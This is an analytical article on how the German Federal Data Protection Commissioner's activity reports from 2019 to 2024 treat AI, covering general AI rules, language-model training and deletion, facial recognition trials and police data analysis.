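# Artificial intelligence in the annual reports of Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner, 2019 to 2024

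## What the activity reports are and how their recommendations work

Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (*Bundesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, BfDI) supervises how federal authorities and some companies handle personal data. The abbreviation refers to both the office, in Bonn, and the person who heads it. Each year the Commissioner sends the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, an activity report (*Tätigkeitsbericht*) that covers inspections, court cases and advice on bills, and includes recommendations for changes in law and practice. Artificial intelligence appears in all six reports for 2019 to 2024, numbered 28 to 33. The recommendations on AI concern general rules, facial recognition and other police uses, and who should supervise AI systems.

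These recommendations do not bind the legislature. The Bundestag can adopt one, weaken it or ignore it without giving a reason. Finding out what happened to a recommendation takes some work, and the best starting point is a table in the reports where the Commissioner notes what has become of the previous year's recommendations.

### The office and its reach

The office has existed since 1978. The Bundestag elects the Commissioner on the government's proposal for a five-year term and can re-elect them once. The government may not give the Commissioner instructions. Ulrich Kelber, a former Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, took office in January 2019 and presented the first five of the six reports. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor from Bonn, succeeded him in September 2024 and presented the sixth. Kelber reported over 320 staff in the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für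 den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2024), and Specht-Riemenschneider reported about 370 a year later in the BfDI's *33. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2025).

The Commissioner supervises the federal public sector, including ministries, the Federal Police, the Federal Criminal Police Office, the intelligence services, the Federal Employment Agency and many of the statutory health insurers. The Commissioner also supervises telecommunications and postal companies. Most other private firms fall to the data protection authorities of the sixteen states, which also supervise the states' own police forces. So the Commissioner can inspect an AI system at the Federal Criminal Police Office, but not one in a carmaker's personnel department. For large foreign platforms, the authority of the EU country where the company has its European headquarters takes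 the lead. For Meta that country is Ireland, as Kelber noted with some impatience in the BfDI's *31. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*.

The main law all these authorities apply is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied across the EU since May 2018 and requires a legal basis, such as consent or a statute, for any processing of personal data. Germany's federal and state authorities adopt joint positions in a conference called the DSK. The national authorities of the EU meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to agree on how to interpret the GDPR. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, is a separate law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations begin in stages, and it requires its own supervisors.

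The office has real power over the bodies in its remit. In the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), Specht-Riemenschneider reports fines totalling 45 million euros against a telecommunications provider. The Commissioner can also issue orders, at least outside the intelligence services, and courts can review them. Kelber issued one in February 2023 over the federal government's Facebook page. The case went to the administrative court in Cologne, and his successor was not satisfied with the outcome. By contrast, the Commissioner cannot enforce a recommendation to the legislature, and it gives a court nothing to review. But a recommendation can reach well beyond the office's remit, since a statute on AI would also bind companies that the Commissioner may not inspect.

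### From Article 59 to a printed paper

Article 59 of the GDPR requires every data protection authority to write an annual report and send it to parliament and government. Section 15 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires the Commissioner to send the report to the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government, and to make it available to the public, the European Commission and the EDPB. Kelber gave the GDPR as the reason for reporting every year in the foreword to the 28th report, the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019 zum Datenschutz* (2020). Starting with the 29th, the reports also cover freedom of information.

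The Bundestag prints the report as an *Unterrichtung*, a paper for its information, and can refer it to committees for discussion. Neither Article 59 nor section 15 requires the Bundestag to vote on the recommendations or the government to answer them. To make the material easier for members to use, Kelber ended each item in the 28th report with the names of the committees it concerned and added a table that sorted all items by committee. The table was still in the 31st report but no longer appears in the contents of the 32nd.

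### The life of a recommendation

A recommendation usually starts as a finding in one of the numbered items, where the Commissioner describes an inspection, a bill or a technical development and concludes that something should change. The Commissioner then repeats the recommendation in the summary at the front, No. 2.1 in each report. Each entry there is a sentence or two long, typically begins "I recommend", usually names an addressee (the legislature, the government, the Bundestag) and gives the number of the item it comes from. Kelber's list in the 28th report had nine entries. His last list, in the 32nd report, had 24, and Specht-Riemenschneider's first had 13.

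A recommendation may be only loosely tied to a finding. One of the AI recommendations in the 33rd report, on the training of AI systems, refers only to Specht-Riemenschneider's introduction, where she makes the same request in one sentence. She says that some of her recommendations go beyond the work of her specialist units and are forward-looking.

The following year's report includes a status table that lists each recommendation with a short note on what has happened since. The table in the 33rd report, which covers the 24 recommendations of the 32nd, shows how widely the outcomes vary. Specht-Riemenschneider marked only one recommendation as fully met. It concerned a website where citizens can see which authorities have exchanged data about them, and even there she noted a point that the legislature had left out. She wrote that another recommendation, for powers to issue orders to the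 intelligence services, "was not taken up".

Most entries lie somewhere in between, and they warrant a little suspicion because the Commissioner is assessing responses to the office's own requests. A request can be described as "taken up" when little has been done. For example, Kelber had asked the legislature to evaluate the wider use of video hearings in court and, where necessary, to write exceptions for sensitive data into the law. According to the status table, the legislature took up these points in the explanatory notes to the statute, but the evaluation and any exceptions were still outstanding. Another entry, on cooperation between the bodies that oversee the intelligence services, contains an argument for the recommendation but no information on whether anybody acted on it.

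After the status table a recommendation can go three ways:

- **Repetition.** The request for stronger powers over the intelligence services was already in the 27th report, as a call for powers to impose sanctions. In the 28th Kelber noted that the legislature had not acted. He asked for corrective powers in the 32nd, and Specht-Riemenschneider asked again in the 33rd.
- **Change.** The Commissioner keeps the aim but alters the wording, the addressee or the scope, often because a bill has moved on in the meantime.
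- **Disappearance.** Kelber wanted an independent body to run the national register of medical implants. The status table in the 33rd report shows that the health ministry still ran it, yet the request is missing from the new list.

A recommendation can therefore disappear from the lists without having been followed, so its absence from a later list doesn't show whether it succeeded. Changes in the reports' layout have made this harder to notice. The 28th report and the BfDI's *29. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* each had a second table for recommendations from older reports. From the BfDI's *30. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* to the 33rd, the contents list a status section for the preceding report only, so a recommendation that the Commissioner does not renew is no longer tracked after one year. The contents of the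 34th report show neither a chapter of recommendations nor a status table, so the 13 recommendations from the 33rd report never got a table showing the status of each. Some recommendations still appear within the 34th report's chapters, such as a group of five on security legislation.

### An example: the employee data law

The call for a law on employee data went through all the other stages but did not succeed. It is relevant to AI because employers can use software to sort job applications or rate performance, and employees are in a poor position to refuse. Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to write more specific rules for employment.

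Kelber had been working on rules on employee data for some time. He sat on an advisory board set up by the labour ministry, and the 29th and 30th reports each have an item on the board. During the pandemic, employers had to check whether their staff were vaccinated, recovered or tested, and Kelber wrote in the introduction to the 30th report that this proved rules on employee data were overdue. In 2022 he chaired the DSK and made employee data one of his two main topics for the year. The DSK adopted a resolution on it, covered in No. 3.2.4 of the 31st report.

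The accompanying recommendation was for the federal government to enact an employee data protection law that would regulate the use of AI at work, set limits on monitoring behaviour and performance, and cover the usual handling of data in job applications. Taken literally, the recommendation was addressed to the wrong body, because the government can propose a statute but only parliament can pass one.

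The status entry in the BfDI's 32nd report is cautiously hopeful. Preparatory work had begun, and the labour and interior ministries had presented proposals on the substance, but there was no ministry draft (*Referentenentwurf*), the text that comes before a cabinet decision and a bill in parliament. Kelber therefore repeated his recommendation under No. 5.2, this time asking the government to present a draft soon. AI at work was still the first example, sensitive employee data was added, and job applications moved to a sentence at the end. The report also covers a resolution on AI and work by the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, so other authorities shared Kelber's concern with the topic.

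Specht-Riemenschneider recorded in the status table of the BfDI's 33rd report that the government had presented the draft, but that the legislative process was not completed before the parliamentary term ended. On a strict reading, the government had done what Kelber asked in the 32nd report, which was to present a draft, but employees gained nothing from it because it had not become law.

In her own recommendation, she asks the legislature to take up the employee data law again, with improvements to its data protection. The same sentence lists at least four other unfinished projects, including a research data law and a reform of the rules on security vetting. The wording no longer includes AI, although AI at work was the first example in the earlier requests.

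By the BfDI's 34th report, the law is mentioned only in the opening interview, where Specht-Riemenschneider says she is watching the plans for it with interest. She expresses hope there but makes no recommendation. The vetting reform from the same sentence had meanwhile passed, though she thought it did not go far enough and gave the authorities too much room to collect data. The comparison suggests that the government's own priorities decided which projects went ahead, and there is little sign that the Commissioner's list did.

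### The six reports side by side

One can roughly gauge how much of each report deals with AI by counting the headings in its table of contents that contain "Künstliche Intelligenz" or its abbreviation "KI", alone or in a compound such as "KI-Verordnung". A chapter heading and the headings beneath it each count once.

| Report | Year covered | Handover to the Bundestag | Commissioner | Headings with AI |
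|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28th | 2019 | 17 June 2020 | Kelber | 1 |
| 29th | 2020 | 2021, no day printed | Kelber | 1 |
| 30th | 2021 | 2022, no day printed | Kelber | 3 |
| 31st | 2022 | 2023, no day printed | Kelber | 3 |
| 32nd | 2023 | 20 March 2024 | Kelber | 5 |
| 33rd | 2024 | 10 April 2025 | Specht-Riemenschneider | 6 |

The number of AI headings did rise, but the counts are a rough measure because the reports differ in length and layout. The 28th report has 92 pages, the 32nd 178 and the 33rd 156. Length alone does not explain a sixfold increase, but it does matter, and the count falls back to three under the same rule in the 34th report, which has 68 pages. Where the Commissioner gives AI its own chapter, the chapter heading adds one to the count, in addition to any headings within the chapter.

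The rule also misses facial recognition, the "intelligent" video surveillance at a Berlin railway station and the police's automated data analysis, because none of them has AI in its heading. It misses the employee data law too. And a single heading can represent a lot of activity. Kelber opened the introduction to the 28th report with AI and called it a focus of his work in 2019, but the rule counts only one heading for that year.

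The 33rd report, in the last row of the table, is only partly Specht-Riemenschneider's work. She took office on 3 September 2024, about two thirds of the way through the year it covers, and she points out that much of the text, including some of the recommendations, dates from before then. She cites the recommendations on her office's role in carrying out the AI Act as an example of what was added after she arrived, but Kelber had made almost the same request, in nearly the same words, the year before.

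## General rules for AI: from explainability to the training of language models

Kelber put AI first in the list of recommendations in the BfDI's 28th report. He asked for a "principle of explainability" in law and wanted anyone who uses AI to observe the seven requirements of the Hambach Declaration, which the DSK had adopted in 2019. The recommendation doesn't specify who should act or define explainability; the definition is in the declaration.

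### The Hambach Declaration

The authorities met at Hambach Castle on 3 April 2019 and chose the title to allude to the crowd that had called for freedom and democracy there in 1832. They wrote that not everything that is technically possible and economically desirable may be put into practice, and that the legislature has to set the main conditions for AI.

Their examples are systems with fairly narrow tasks, such as recognising tumours or detecting depression from a person's voice. In another example, a company wanted to assess job applications without human prejudice. It trained the system on past successful applications, which were mostly from men, and the system rated women much lower.

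The authorities derived their seven requirements from law that already applied, chiefly the GDPR:

1. AI must not turn people into objects. This follows from the guarantee of human dignity. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can demand that a human step in, put their own view and contest the decision.
2. AI may serve only constitutionally legitimate purposes, and it does not suspend purpose limitation, the rule that new uses of data must be compatible with the reason for collecting them. The authorities expressly included the use of personal data for training.
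3. AI must be transparent, comprehensible and explainable. Explaining the result is not enough. People must also be able to follow the process and see how a decision came about, for as long as the system is in use.
4. AI must avoid discrimination. Operators have to look for hidden bias before they start using a system and keep monitoring it afterwards.
5. Data minimisation applies. Developers typically want large amounts of training data, but they may process personal data only as far as necessary, and sometimes anonymous data will do.
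6. Somebody must be responsible. That party also has to stop outsiders from manipulating the system's results, and will usually need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned.
7. AI needs technical and organisational standards. No specific ones existed in 2019. The authorities warned that a person's data do not become pseudonymous just because the person seems to disappear in a large dataset.

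The DSK later turned these requirements into a position paper with practical measures for planning and running AI systems. The second and fifth requirements suit a tumour detector reasonably well but are much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers gather text from all over the web and often cannot say in advance what people will use the model for.

### Explainability and the control of algorithms

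Even if explainability already followed from the GDPR, Kelber may have wanted a new law to fill a gap in the existing duty. The GDPR obliges organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", but this duty clearly covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. A statutory principle could also cover decisions in which a clerk approves whatever the software proposes.

Kelber did not make this argument in the recommendation, but in No. 4.4 of the 28th report he gave an example of what was at stake. Insurers can use AI to offer lower contributions for healthy behaviour. A change in someone's habits, or a newly discovered predisposition to an illness, may then automatically affect their next bill or even lead to the loss of their cover.

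The Data Ethics Commission had a more detailed plan. The federal government set it up in July 2018 with 16 members, including Kelber and Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein. It had about a year, and in October 2019 it delivered a unanimous report with 75 recommendations. The members wrote about "algorithmic systems" in general, because conventional software can raise the same ethical questions as machine learning. They proposed that the rules for a system should depend on how much harm it could do, as Kelber set out in No. 4.6:

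| Level | Potential for harm | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, audits |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, a live interface for continuous supervision |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Full or partial ban |

The commission wanted an EU regulation on algorithms to contain the basic principles, including rules on which systems are permissible and what rights people have. Kelber recommended writing the commission's proposals into law. This recommendation appears at the end of No. 4.6 but has no separate entry in the list at the front of the report.

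Judging by its headings, the 29th report (for 2020) contained little on general rules. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In June the EDPB, where Kelber represented the German authorities, issued a joint opinion on it with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions.

The AI Act resembles the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid in outline, with bans at the top and few duties at the bottom, but it is milder in the middle. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, and the Act has no general requirement for a live interface. Kelber's recommendation was probably not responsible for the result, since the European Commission had been working on a risk-based approach with its own experts.

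Explainability had less success. It is missing from Kelber's last list of recommendations, in the 32nd report, and from his successor's first. The closest provision in the AI Act is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This helps when a clerk signs whatever the software proposes, but the right covers only particular cases and falls well short of a general principle that people must be able to understand how a system works.

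### Language models and the problem of deletion

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily stopped the company from processing Italian users' data, and in April the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the national authorities' investigations. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so no single authority led the investigations.

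In May 2023, Kelber gave the Bundestag's digital committee a written statement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The statement covers the subject more fully than the 32nd report (for 2023), but it did not lead to a formal recommendation. The BfDI's 33rd report lists the recommendations from the year before, and three of them concern AI, though none is about generative AI. The three deal with supervisors for the AI Act, employee data, and data analysis by the police and intelligence services.

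Specht-Riemenschneider took up the more technical problem of how to delete personal data from a trained model in No. 3.2.2 of the 33rd report. The operator of a customer database can find a person's record and delete it, but a language model has no such records. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. What the model learns about a person is spread over many of these numbers, so searching them for a name would find nothing. The same numbers also affect the model's output on unrelated subjects.

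The model may still be able to reproduce the data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses. Memorisation, as researchers call this, is more likely when a passage appears many times in the training data, but it can also happen with rare passages.

Developers can filter the data before training, for example by removing telephone numbers. This reduces the risk, but it misses some personal data and cannot fix a model that has already been trained. They can also filter the output, so that a chatbot refuses to give certain information. This does not change the model, and a user may get round the filter by rephrasing the question. Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it.

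False statements are even harder to deal with, because a model can invent a detail such as a date of birth, so there may be no document to delete. In April 2024 the Austrian organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person.

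"Unlearning" is meant to change the model itself. The most reliable method is to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters until the model is unlikely to produce the information. This can damage the model's other abilities, and it is hard to prove that the information is gone. Sometimes a different prompt or a little further training brings it back. Removing one document may also achieve little if others contain the same facts.

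The GDPR gives people rights to correction and deletion whatever the technology. In its May 2024 report, the EDPB's task force said that companies cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a breach. It also said that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but not enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. The report left open whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for collecting its training data, because the national investigations were still going on.

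### Does the model contain personal data?

If a trained model contains no personal data, people have rights over the training data and over what a chatbot writes about them, but no right to have the model itself changed. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view in a discussion paper in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and their relationships, and no information about identifiable people.

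In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to examine each case. To count as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anybody can extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Developers have to document why they think their model meets this test. The test is sensible, but developers will find it hard to know beforehand what evidence an authority will accept.

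The EDPB also said that in serious cases an authority may order a developer to delete a model that was trained unlawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use, although the authority can still act against the breach.

Between 10 July and 31 August 2025, Specht-Riemenschneider held a public consultation on personal data in AI models. She asked seven questions, including whether large language models contain personal data and how people can enforce their rights. She also invited participants to a round table. Her office evaluated 30 submissions from researchers, businesses, civil society and practitioners. In No. 6.2 of the BfDI's 34th report, she calls the results a basis for her further thinking on memorised data but gives no answer of her own there.

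### A legal basis for training

A developer first needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is rarely practical for text from the web, since the developer has no contact with most of the people whose data it contains. Companies therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6 of the GDPR. This ground has three conditions: the company must pursue a lawful interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that AI training can meet these conditions, depending on the case.

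In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, who could object but would not be asked for consent. It paused the plan in June at the request of the Irish data protection authority, so item 7.3.11 of the 33rd report is titled "No AI training at Meta" (*Kein KI-Training bei Meta*). Specht-Riemenschneider sent the report to the Bundestag on 10 April 2025, and four days later Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training. A consumer organisation sought an injunction, but on 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it and found, on a preliminary assessment, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

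In the same 33rd report, Specht-Riemenschneider recommended that the legislature create a legal basis for training AI. She explained in half a sentence that the technology is important for the future and needs sufficient legal certainty. She referred to one legal basis in the list of recommendations but to several in the introduction. That may only be loose wording, but several would make more sense, because a federal agency and a company that collects text from the web are in quite different legal positions.

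The case for a new law is strongest for public authorities. The GDPR does not let them rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks, so they usually need a statute, and older statutes were not written with AI training in mind. The 34th report (No. 6.4) describes a language model at the Federal Employment Agency that can help staff draft replies to general enquiries from the public. When Specht-Riemenschneider's staff examined it, the legal basis for using data to train the AI was one of the main issues.

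Companies have a different problem with sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. They cannot process it on the basis of legitimate interests alone, and a large collection of web text will almost certainly contain some. The German legislature has room to write rules for public tasks, but it cannot simply add a general legal ground for private companies to the GDPR. Only the EU can do that, and the recommendation does not specify which legislature it is addressed to.

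The EDPB's opinion and the Cologne decision partly support the objection that companies do not need a new legal ground. But neither gives smaller developers much certainty, because the EDPB left the answer to individual cases and the court dealt with one company's plan in urgent proceedings.

The other objection, which seems to me more serious, is that a new law might weaken protection. When a company uses someone's data on the ground of legitimate interests, that person has a right to object, and the company has to weigh that person's interests. A statute could settle the balance in advance for everyone and, depending on its design, remove the right to object. Whether the recommendation would help or harm people therefore depends on safeguards it does not mention.

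In No. 6.2 of the 34th report, Specht-Riemenschneider again calls on the legislature to create specific legal bases, because the existing ones often do not suit the way AI systems work. Until it does, she writes, the supervisory authorities have to provide guidance by interpreting current law. Her office published such guidance for federal agencies that want to use chatbots and similar systems.

In the opening interview she explains why current law fits AI poorly. Transparency, purpose limitation and accountability come from fifty-year-old data protection law, whose drafters had very different kinds of processing in mind. The Hambach Declaration had applied the same principles to AI with much more confidence.

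By then the European Commission had made its own proposal, the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. This package of changes to EU digital law would state in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to safeguards that include a right to object. In No. 5.1 of the 34th report, Specht-Riemenschneider welcomes the aim of clarifying when training with personal data is allowed. She wants the law to treat training for the common good differently from purely commercial training, though this distinction is hard to make when hospitals and advertising agencies can use the same model.

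She has doubts about the procedure because an omnibus package leaves the responsible bodies less time. She thinks changes this far-reaching need an impact assessment and careful debate. At the end of 2025, the proposal was still in the EU's legislative process, and Germany had not passed the general legal basis for AI training that she had asked for.

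## Facial recognition and AI in policing and intelligence

Specht-Riemenschneider asked for a new law to permit AI training. Kelber had earlier recommended, in the BfDI's 28th report (for 2019), that the state not use facial recognition in public spaces because of its error rate and the lack of a legal basis. Both reasons go back to a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station.

### The Südkreuz pilot

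The Interior Ministry, the Federal Police and the railway company Deutsche Bahn began the trial in August 2017. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition pilot begins at Berlin train station*, 300 people volunteered for six months and had their names and faces stored in a database. Three facial recognition systems searched for them among the passers-by. The volunteers also carried small transmitters, which showed the police when the software had missed someone. The ministry later extended the trial to a year.

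The Federal Criminal Police Office had tested the technology at Mainz central station about ten years earlier. FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, wrote in 2017 that this and similar tests had failed largely because people did not look into the camera. The software needs at least a roughly frontal view to pick up features such as the eyes and cheekbones.

A facial recognition system converts each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template, and compares it with the templates in the database. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false alarms, so a hit rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

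In October 2018 the ministry and the Federal Police announced a hit rate of over 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of under 0.1 percent. Horst Seehofer, then interior minister, said the systems had proved effective and could be introduced widely. The Federal Police saw the software as an aid to officers, who would check an alarm before acting on it, and argued that combining systems could reduce false alarms further.

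The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80 percent came from counting all three systems together. If an alarm from any one system is enough, the police miss fewer people but get the false alarms of all three. Requiring two systems to agree reduces false alarms, but the police then miss more wanted people. The best hit rate and the best false-alarm rate therefore require different set-ups.

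A made-up example shows what the published rates could mean at a busy station. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are on the wanted list. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the upper limit of what the ministry announced, the software would raise about 100 false alarms. With a hit rate of 80 percent, it would find eight of the ten wanted people. About 93 percent of all alarms would be wrong. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the ten false alarms would outnumber the eight correct ones.

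A longer wanted list makes this worse, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. The trial's database held only about 300 faces.

An officer can dismiss many false alarms by comparing two photographs, which supports the police's interpretation of the results. Other false alarms lead to identity checks of people who have done nothing wrong. Kelber considered the error rate far too high for live operation. He also had basic doubts about the test's design and therefore the value of its results.

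### Kelber's wider objection

Facial recognition affects everyone who walks past the camera, because the software has to analyse each face to check whether the police are looking for that person. In a parliamentary question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten* (2017), Green members of the Bundestag described the technology as the mass capture and analysis of faces and behaviour. Kelber called its use a deep intrusion into fundamental rights and found no statute that permitted it. Opponents of the project argued in Endstation's *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the trial at Südkreuz station was itself illegal, because the police knew of no actual danger there while it ran.

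In No. 6.2 of the 28th report, Kelber also argued that cameras are already everywhere, so the police would not need to collect new images. In his experience, legal limits on access to data tend to disappear one after another. He thought that once a law allowed facial recognition for some purposes, others might follow, and he wanted a broad public debate before any such law was passed.

This argument would hold even for software that made no mistakes. The short recommendation at the front of the report omits it and cites only the error rate and the lack of a legal basis. Developers can reduce the error rate and parliament can create a legal basis, so the wording left the government a way to introduce facial recognition while meeting both of Kelber's stated objections.

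A second trial at Südkreuz began on 18 June 2019 and tested whether software could recognise dangerous situations. Actors and others simulated scenes such as a person lying on the ground, abandoned luggage or a gathering crowd. The software was meant to alert the control rooms of the railway and the Federal Police. According to the manufacturers, its facial recognition functions were switched off.

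Kelber had more influence here because he could advise on the plans beforehand. The organisers had wanted to include the whole station on test days, but he persuaded them to use only certain marked-off areas and to put up more and better-placed signs.

### From a ban to a stocktaking

Commissioner Kelber initially got the outcome he wanted when Seehofer removed automatic facial recognition from a draft of the new Federal Police Act in January 2020, though political resistance probably mattered more than Kelber's recommendation. The reform failed in the Bundesrat in 2021 (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026).

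By then the debate had moved to the EU. In June 2021, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor used their joint opinion on the AI Act to call for a general ban on using AI to recognise faces, gait, voices and other human features in public spaces. The German coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, which took office that December, also rejected biometric surveillance in its coalition agreement.

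Also in 2021, the year covered by the 30th report, Kelber held a public consultation on the use of AI in criminal investigations and in preventing danger, the two main tasks of the German police. In the 31st report (for 2022, No. 4.4.2), he asked for an expert commission to review AI in law enforcement.

This request was more modest than a ban, and narrower than his call in the 28th report for a moratorium on new security laws while the existing ones were evaluated. It addressed a problem made obvious by the Südkreuz trial, in which the bodies that wanted the technology had run the test, chosen the headline figures and drawn the conclusions. An independent commission could have compared the results of such trials with experience in daily police work, and asked whether older methods would have done as well.

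A commission might also have served as an excuse to put off decisions, but the BfDI's 32nd report (for 2023) records that the legislature had not taken up the proposal.

### The 2023 judgment on data analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court meanwhile dealt with police use of data analysis platforms. Police forces keep data in many separate systems, such as case files, wanted lists and records of seized phones. An analysis platform searches these systems together and shows links between people, addresses and events that an officer might never find by hand. The police in Hesse used such a platform, based on software from the US company Palantir. Hamburg had a similar legal provision but had not used it.

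On 16 February 2023 the court found both states' provisions unconstitutional. It declared Hamburg's void and gave Hesse until the end of September to write a new one. The judges did not reject automated analysis as such. They distinguished two ways in which it interferes with people's control over their own data:

- The police use data for a purpose other than the one for which they collected it. Somebody who reported a burglary may turn up in an unrelated investigation.
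- The analysis produces new knowledge. Pieces of information that reveal little on their own can add up to something close to a profile of a person.

The severity of the second interference depends on the amount and type of data and on the method. A simple licence plate search is relatively mild. Software that searches on its own for suspicious patterns is much more intrusive, and the court saw a particular danger in self-learning systems, whose results people may be unable to trace. It also warned of discriminatory results.

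More intrusive analysis requires stricter conditions. Analysis without tight limits is permissible only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if there are concrete signs of a danger to them. The legislature can accept a lower threshold if it restricts the data and the methods in the statute. The provisions in Hesse and Hamburg did not meet these conditions because they allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent future crimes without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger.

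Both were state laws, outside Kelber's supervision, but the court's standard applies to the federal authorities too. In No. 7.1 of the 32nd report, he called for clear legal bases for such analysis by the police and the intelligence services. A year later, in the BfDI's 33rd report (for 2024), Specht-Riemenschneider found that the intelligence services still lacked clear legal bases for it.

The gap matters more for the intelligence services than for an ordinary police force. The services work largely in secret and often collect data well before any concrete danger exists, so most of the people in their files will never learn of an analysis and cannot challenge it in court. Independent inspection has to make up for this. In the BfDI's 34th report (for 2025), Specht-Riemenschneider uses the same point against a government plan to take supervision of the services away from her office.

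In that report, the Commissioner considers the new law on the Military Counterintelligence Service the first of the three federal intelligence laws to address the Constitutional Court's outstanding demands comprehensively, although she lists several defects. She again recommends that the government meet those demands in full in the laws governing all three services.

Specht-Riemenschneider had a clearer success on police data retention. In a bill to reduce bureaucracy, the Interior Ministry proposed giving the Federal Criminal Police Office more time before it has to check whether to delete a record. It also proposed that a new entry about a person would extend the storage of older ones. She had two days to comment and argued that deletion checks protect people such as those acquitted in court. The ministry then dropped the clause on older entries. This affects AI indirectly, because an analysis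 platform can only connect data that the police have stored.

### The security package of 2024

After a man killed three people with a knife in Solingen in August 2024, the coalition gave up some of its reservations about biometrics. Its "security package" included a counter-terrorism bill that would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police search the internet for faces, for example by comparing a photograph of an unknown suspect with pictures on social media. The bill also provided for automated data analysis.

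Specht-Riemenschneider had been in office for less than a week when the coalition introduced the package in the Bundestag. In the heading of No. 3.3.3 of the 33rd report, she called for thoroughness and proportionality. There was some cause for this in the bill. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024) listed expected increases in software and staff costs that could not yet be quantified.

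Finding a face on the internet within a reasonable time requires collecting a huge number of pictures beforehand and computing a template for each face. But the AI Act prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet. Searching a small, selected set of pictures might avoid the ban, but would be much less useful to an investigator who does not know where to look.

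The Bundestag passed the package on 18 October 2024. The Bundesrat rejected the counter-terrorism bill the same day, and the coalition broke up a few weeks later. Several conservative-led states wanted broader powers, so data protection was not the main objection. Another part of the package became law and allows the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees to compare asylum seekers' photographs with pictures from the internet to establish their identity.

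### Limits in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for live cameras. It treats facial recognition at a distance as "remote biometric identification" and, since 2 February 2025, has prohibited the police from using it in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions:

1. The police are searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons.
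2. There is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack.
3. The police want to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, a court or an independent authority must normally approve the use beforehand. In urgent cases the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, and no decision that harms a person may rest on the software's result alone.

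Police can rely on the exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it. The state may set stricter rules or pass no such law, so the German legislature could have followed Kelber's recommendation on real-time police use by doing nothing.

The EU AI Act's protection against facial recognition has large gaps. The Act treats systems that investigators use to search recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them. It does not cover national security, so the intelligence services are governed by national law and the constitution instead.

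### Facial recognition in the new Federal Police Act

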